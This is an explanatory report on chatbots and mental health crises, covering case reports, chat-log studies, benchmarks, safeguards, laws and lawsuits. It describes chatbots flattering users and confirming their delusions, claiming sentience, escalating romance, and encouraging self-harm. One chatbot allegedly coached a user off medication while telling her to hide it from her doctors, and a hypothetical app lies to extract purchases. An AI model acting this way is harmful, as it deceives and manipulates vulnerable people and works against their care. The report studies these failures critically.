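The researchers who tested Woebot and Therabot took safety precautions, but these are usually missing when someone who is elated or desperate turns to a general assistant. In the worst known cases, people have developed delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't shift) with a chatbot's encouragement, or have died by suicide after confiding in one. It is much harder to establish how often this happens and how far the chatbot is responsible.

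### How a conversation can make a crisis worse

A man in his thirties went to an emergency department after sleeping about five hours in six nights. A week earlier he had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and since then he had talked at length to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports the case and quotes from the chat transcript.

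ChatGPT mostly agreed with the man's claims, which a friend would probably have questioned. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him "you might be a prototype for what's next". It then offered him ideas for branding and promoting his revelations. A model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies, so once it has called someone a visionary, more praise may fit the conversation better than sudden doubt. Therapists sometimes disagree with clients on purpose, so that clients can see their own view as one of several. Cavalera and colleagues call these disagreements "calibrated mismatches" and argue that chatbots tend not to provide them.

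Friends also get tired and end a conversation, but the man later wrote that his was "never-ending because the computer can always reply". He began to ignore his family, friends and doctors, the people most likely to object. At the hospital he refused an antipsychotic drug, saying that ChatGPT's advice had influenced him.

Long conversations may also weaken a model's safeguards. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts. The models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of their replies, and in 41.1% when they also received the previous 350 messages.

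Agreement can deepen despair in a similar way, but it is not always harmful. If a woman writes that she is in unbearable pain and nobody would miss her, a good reply acknowledges the pain without agreeing that nobody would miss her. The greater danger may be that nobody else knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, any of whom could have gone to see her.

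In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in which a person's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's flattery and invented facts. They call it provisional. Experiments support some of the steps, but the evidence for the whole sequence comes from individual cases.

### Case reports and hospital records

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the man's illness and describe any contribution from ChatGPT as speculative. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and lost access to ChatGPT at around the same time. ChatGPT had also given him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan. The case is better evidence for the narrower claim that a chatbot can encourage someone to refuse treatment while they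 are too ill to judge the advice.

In other cases the illness may have come first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have slowed his recovery but probably didn't start his illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can have physical causes.

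Hospital records cover many more people but in less detail. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). PsyPost reports that they found notes about chatbots for 126 patients and judged that 38 of them had experienced potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions (11 patients).

Those 38 people are 0.07% of all patients but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure measures the rate of harm, since staff may never ask about chatbots and may be more likely to mention them when something has gone wrong. Such notes became more common over time, though growing awareness among staff may explain part of the increase. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with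 severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. An AI model labelled each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, and in a check its labels matched human ones 77.9% of the time.

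The chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. This is a correlation, and users who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write romantically and to keep talking.

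Two researchers also checked by hand every message the AI had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or assisted self-harm. It did worse with 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

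These percentages describe conversations that had gone badly, so they can't show how common such conversations are. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm, so it is difficult to tell which behaviours are dangerous and which are just common in long chats.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how many weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of three problems. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number at more than one billion. The last column assumes that the rates haven't changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

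| Possible sign | Weekly users | Of 800 million | Of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI warns that small measurement errors matter here too. Suppose that 500 in every million users are truly at risk, and that a detector recognises 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else:

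- People at risk whom it flags: 500 × 0.9 = 450
- Other people whom it flags: 999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total flagged: about 1,450, or 0.145%

The detector would make the problem look nearly three times as common as it is, and only 31% of the people it flagged would be at risk. The error rates in this example are invented, and OpenAI doesn't give the real ones. Its estimates could also be too low, because some people in crisis never mention it to ChatGPT.

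### Cause and coincidence

Even a perfect count of users in crisis wouldn't show how many ChatGPT had harmed. People in distress look for someone to talk to, and chatbots are free and available at night. Among a billion users, an illness that struck one person in 10,000 each year would affect 100,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would keep using the chatbot as they became ill, leaving long, strange chat histories. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

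The same uncertainty prevents anyone from concluding that chatbots are safe. A serious effect on a few thousand vulnerable people could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Hospital records may also miss benefits, since someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide may never become a patient. Thirty of the lonely students who used Replika said it had talked them out of suicide. Chatbots may prevent more deaths than they contribute to, but this wouldn't excuse the failures, just as a hospital's successful operations don't excuse giving a patient the wrong drug.

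A transcript can strengthen the evidence that a chatbot caused harm if it shows that an idea first appeared in the chatbot's reply and that the person then acted on it. To estimate an overall effect, researchers need data that only the companies have. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. Companies could also give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users first and compare how the two groups fare.

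### Eight warning signs in a single answer

A company can observe its chatbot's behaviour much more easily than it can observe a user's health. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, therefore propose monitoring the chatbot. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, chose eight behaviours that have a plausible path to psychological harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a reader can recognise in one answer:

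- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human past, such as a childhood
- claiming a physical body
- claiming emotions
- encouraging attachment, for instance by asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake
- presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, or as better than them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

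Their system first converts each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. For each behaviour, a simple statistical model uses these numbers to select answers that might contain it. A language model then classifies each selected answer three times, and the system uses the majority result. The first stage saves money because the language model doesn't have to process most answers. In a test against human labels, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the true examples, averaged across the eight behaviours.

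The system flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 replies from the conversations behind *DelusionEval* and in 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a broad collection of conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the system is supposed to flag a reply only if the language model agrees, but the language model flagged just 0.4% of the WildChat replies when it judged all of them on its own. Akpinar and colleagues caution against treating any of these rates as the true frequency of the behaviours.

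The behaviours cluster, which may be the more useful finding. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do the same. A company could therefore ignore a single "I feel sad about that" and respond to a run of such replies. Researchers still need to show that these runs predict harm to users. The list also has an important gap, because none of the eight behaviours covers a chatbot telling a frightened man "yes, they are following you". Recognising that answer as dangerous requires knowing something about the man.

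### How newer models answer people at risk

Newer models handle obvious crises much better than GPT-4o did. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model versions. In results published in August 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newest models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide when the danger was plain.

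Models did worse when a user presented the crisis as a task, such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly combined helpful and harmful content in the same answer, for example by urging the user to seek support while still writing the text. Refusing every such request would fail novelists and grieving people, so the model has to infer who is asking from the rest of the conversation.

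*DelusionEval* tested models on real conversations from 18 users. Each model read a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge then scored. Delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, but in only 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies. Moore and colleagues had chosen the conversations because they had gone wrong, so some improvement was likely with any model. The fairer comparison is between 50.3% for the rerun GPT-4o and 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. Progress was uneven, with one version of Grok 4.20 still scoring about 70%.

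A reply can avoid doing harm and still give too little help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages, and each final reply was scored against a clinician's list of what it should do.

| Share of criteria met | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
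| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Directing the person to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards getting help 35.3% of the time, and 5.5% of these conversations offered no route to a person. The test is strict because it gives no credit for a helpline mentioned only in an earlier reply. The researchers also have only weak evidence that higher scores match clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

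### Harm without exploitation

A chatbot can do serious harm without its maker exploiting anyone. OpenAI gained nothing obvious when ChatGPT advised a man against taking his medication. This is better described as a defect, meaning the product did something its maker didn't want and its user had no reason to expect.

A company is negligent if it knows, or ought to know, about a defect and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations and that its filters have sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. It says it is working on both problems, but it can no longer treat such failures as unforeseeable. Families who have sued AI companies argue that the companies knew enough to act.

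The same behaviour becomes exploitation when a company keeps it for profit. Judging from the chat logs, this could happen if a companion company that charges by the message found that isolated customers talk for twice as long after their companion claims to love them, and decided to keep the claim. Better training may be enough to correct a defect, but a company that profits from customers believing their companion is alive has a reason to resist the correction.

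### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The main safeguard is training the model to respond better. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimated that an October 2025 update cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65% to 80%. Clinicians judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

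OpenAI also shows crisis lines, such as 988 in the US, and suggests breaks during long sessions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering. OpenAI says such models apply its safety guidelines more consistently, but in *DelusionEval* a higher reasoning setting made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. Transluce found that consumer chatbot apps were generally no safer than the versions sold to software developers, apart from their banners listing sources of help.

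Other safeguards bring in another person, such as a reviewer or a parent. OpenAI has human reviewers, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failed alerts to parents. The group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens fell short in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

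Alerts would be difficult to get right even if the software worked as designed. If only a third of flagged teenagers were at risk, as in the calculation above, two out of three alerts would frighten a family unnecessarily. A stricter threshold would miss more teenagers in danger. Some teenagers would also stop confiding in the chatbot if they expected it to tell their parents. That could be good if they talked to a friend instead, but bad if they talked to nobody.

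A simpler option is for clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about alcohol and sleep. The hospital care plan for the man who thought his brain was perfected included "no ChatGPT", and he agreed to keep to it after he went home. Such a restriction is easier to justify for a few weeks of acute illness than as a permanent rule, particularly for someone with few people to talk to.

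Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots write, and it can't show whether anyone then calls a helpline. A company could find out by randomly varying how its chatbot suggests help. It might show some users a helpline number and offer others help writing to a friend, then ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone. Each version would have to meet the best current standard of care, and independent clinicians would need the power to stop the test.

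## How laws and courts draw the line

Companies adopted most of the safeguards for people in crisis by choice, but governments are starting to require some of them. Some laws regulate what a company discloses, how it designs a chatbot or the purpose it offers the chatbot for, while others depend on the user's age or on what happens to the user. The same use can therefore be legal in one place and illegal in another.

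### Manipulation and vulnerability in the EU

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning exploitation itself. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, took effect on 2 February 2025. According to inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, a violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a chatbot breaks either ban only if it meets all of that ban's conditions.

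The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate users. This matters for chatbots, which can learn manipulative behavior in training. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat "lawful persuasion" as outside the ban.

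To break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, a system must exploit a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it doesn't have to use a manipulative technique. This list is narrower than most philosophical accounts of exploitation, and loneliness isn't on it. A lonely 15-year-old is covered because of her age, and a man with severe depression may be covered because of a disability. A healthy, employed man of 45 who is lonely after a divorce probably isn't covered, although a company that manipulates him could still break Article 5(1)(a).

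Both bans also apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour or has that as its objective. For manipulation, this means "appreciably impairing" someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. A companion that uses "before you go" to keep a user for an extra minute has changed his behaviour. One minute would be hard to call material, but an hour every night might be.

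Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mention physical, psychological and financial harm, including harm that builds up over time. Unlocking one voice message for €2 is a trivial loss, but unlocking 200 a month would cost €400, which a pensioner might well need for food.

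### California and New York

In the US, states have done most of the legislating. Twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

Most of California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*. The law's text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, which include "meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship. That could cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. The company must also publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone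 injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Disclosure corrects a false belief, but people can become attached to a chatbot that they know is software. California's newer law, SB 1119, therefore regulates how chatbots behave with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its child-safety duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from, among other things:

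- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering a child excessively

By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use memories of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

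When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's chatbot law lets the company notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The crisis line option gives some protection to a teenager who would be in more danger if her parents knew. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that companies will have to alert parents.

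The timing of SB 1119 creates a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but the duties that replace them don't start until July 2027. California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so for the first half of 2027, neither law appears to require a company to remind a 14-year-old to take a break. Companies must still have a suicide protocol during that period.

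New York also has an older law about disclosure and a newer one about design. The older law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has since November 2025 required a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and a notice, at the start and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human. But it covers only systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It also excludes systems mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that its general assistant isn't covered, although most people who sought company from AI in Kirk and colleagues' UK survey used such an assistant.

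The newer law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers nearly any generative AI that people can converse with. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the bill as passed, bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret, but others are common in friendly conversation, including flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The chatbot also can't use personal or health information that the child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties run up to $25,000 per violation and that the state attorney general can ask a court to shut the chatbot down.

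These restrictions apply to everyone whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who refuses an age check will get the version for children.

### Therapy, medical devices and unfair practices

Illinois regulates AI according to what it is used for. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

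A purpose test is simple to apply when a company calls its product a therapist. But a company can avoid the test by calling the product a friend, even if users bring it the same problems. The law could therefore bar a chatbot that has reduced depression in a trial while allowing the sale of an untested companion.

Purpose also matters to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025. California's SB 1119 restricts chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children unless the chatbots are designed to do so and the FDA regulates them as medical devices.

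The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. This definition fits exploitation rather well, because someone already attached to a companion chatbot can't easily avoid a price rise. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into several companies about the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. An inquiry gathers information and isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

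China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025, which would protect adults as well as children. The draft would forbid companies to design services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Emotional companion services would also have to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who want to leave. This would address the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

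The table sorts the enacted laws by what they mainly regulate.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Protects | Mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force | All ages | Outcome, combined with manipulation or a listed vulnerability |
| California SB 243 | In force | All ages, with extra duties for known minors | Disclosure and crisis response |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start July 2027 | Under-18s | Design |
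| New York's 2025 law | In force | All ages | Disclosure and crisis response |
| New York's 2026 law | Starts January 2027 | Under-18s | Design |
| Illinois's therapy law | In force | People seeking therapy | Purpose |

### One app under two laws

Suppose a company sells a companion app called Wren in New York and France. Wren tells users that it is software at the start of every session and every three hours. It refers anyone with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line and remembers past conversations.

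Maya, who is 16, tells Wren on Monday that she is dreading a chemistry exam. On Tuesday evening, Wren asks how the exam went. She says she thinks she failed. Wren suggests that she talk to her teacher, and she does.

Daniel is 45 and recently divorced. Wren's software has learned that he spends most after midnight, when he talks about his marriage. One night, it falsely tells him that its voice will fade for ever unless he buys a memory pack before morning. It uses the same trick to sell him other things, and over five months he spends €6,000 and falls behind on his rent.

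| | New York's 2026 law | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's exam | Illegal from 1 January 2027 | Legal |
| Daniel's purchases | Not covered, once Wren has verified that he is an adult | Probably illegal |

Wren breaks New York's law with Maya because it uses something personal she told it more than 12 hours earlier, even though the question was kind and the advice helped. Under Article 5, the company hasn't exploited anything and Maya hasn't been harmed. California's SB 1119 is a compromise under which Wren's memory would be off by default, but one of Maya's parents could turn it on.

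Wren uses a deceptive technique that leads Daniel to buy things he wouldn't have bought if he had known the truth, and he may lose his home. That meets each condition of Article 5(1)(a). If the company's lie had led him to buy only one memory pack, for €15, the case would probably fail for lack of significant harm. New York's law, by contrast, would apply to a similar lie told to Maya even if she bought nothing, because the lie presents Wren as alive.

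Daniel would still have some protection in New York, where general consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. US states are using such laws against chatbot companies.

### What the courts have decided

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of federal court dockets and the websites of attorneys general. The most important ruling so far only allowed a case to continue.

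In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that defects in the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred all her claims, and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

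On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case, along with a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and let the other claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

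The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and Garcia ended the case in October. Moen reports that three other family suits against the company also ended that month after settlements. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the docket. Nobody tested her evidence at trial, and no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

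States have brought many of the newer suits. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had endangered children. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

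Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Their central claim is close to an argument about exploitation. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

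Families and users have filed dozens more suits against OpenAI. In one from October, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that before she died, GPT-4o made her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A father is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot deepened his adult son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Google responded that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line many times.

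The table separates allegations from answers and rulings in three of the best-known disputes.

| Dispute | Alleged | Defendant's answer | Ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and Character.AI | A defective app caused a boy's death | Free speech bars the claims, and the app isn't a product | Most claims could proceed; then settled |
| Raine family and OpenAI | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old in planning his suicide | ChatGPT didn't cause his death, and he misused it | No finding of liability by 25 October 2026 |
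| Eight states and OpenAI | ChatGPT harms children, and OpenAI deceives the public about its safety | It has strong protections for young users, though no system is perfect | Nothing by 25 October 2026 |

### Free expression

Conway's distinction between a defect and an idea works best for features such as age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes. New York's newer law is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it restricts what the chatbot says. For example, if a 17-year-old asks whether *Wuthering Heights* is a love story, an answer framed as a personal opinion would break the law.

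The law's vagueness makes this problem worse. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that is unsure what is prohibited may remove more than the law requires.

This objection is much weaker against rules on deception. US courts have long allowed states to punish misleading commercial claims, so a company would struggle to defend Wren's lie about its fading voice as free expression. States also have a strong case for stopping a chatbot from encouraging a child to harm herself. The case for restricting flattery and opinions is less clear, and no court has yet ruled on New York's restrictions.

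### Losing access to support

Some companies may respond to strict rules by excluding young people. The Business Council, a New York business group, warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The final version exempts research and technical assistants only if they can't respond on other topics, so a homework tutor that can also talk about a bad day at school would have to follow all 12 restrictions.

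The rules could also prevent useful care. A therapy chatbot that asked a 16-year-old about her mood each week and compared the answers would be using health information from earlier sessions. New York's law, as passed, has no exemption for a chatbot that does this under medical supervision. California's law allows for regulated devices, and OpenAI supported it partly because it keeps useful AI tools available to teenagers.

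Supporters of strict rules can reply that Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests a chatbot can be useful without acting like a friend. But that trial involved adults, and some teenagers in distress may not confide in anything that seems cold. A state that bans warm chatbots for children should find out whether those children then talk to a person, use an unregulated app or tell nobody.

### Proving what caused a death

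In a wrongful death case, the family generally has to prove that the person would probably have lived if the company had acted properly. Suicide usually has several causes, and population studies can't show which of them contributed to a particular person's death. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI denied causing their son's death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

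Still, a court has to decide whether this chatbot more likely than not contributed to this death, not whether chatbots increase suicide in general, and it may be able to read the whole conversation. If the Wans can produce the 25-day plan and show that their daughter followed it day by day, their case will be much stronger than one based on heavy use alone. But OpenAI could argue that she had already decided to stop the drug and would have found a plan elsewhere.

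Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by penalising a company's conduct instead of the harm it causes. New York's attorney general won't have to prove that anyone was injured to seek a penalty, and Article 5 requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely. This lets the state act before a child dies, but it also means that New York could fine Wren's maker for asking Maya about her exam. California's SB 1119 lets public prosecutors seek penalties without proof of injury, but a family that sues must show that a violation caused actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.
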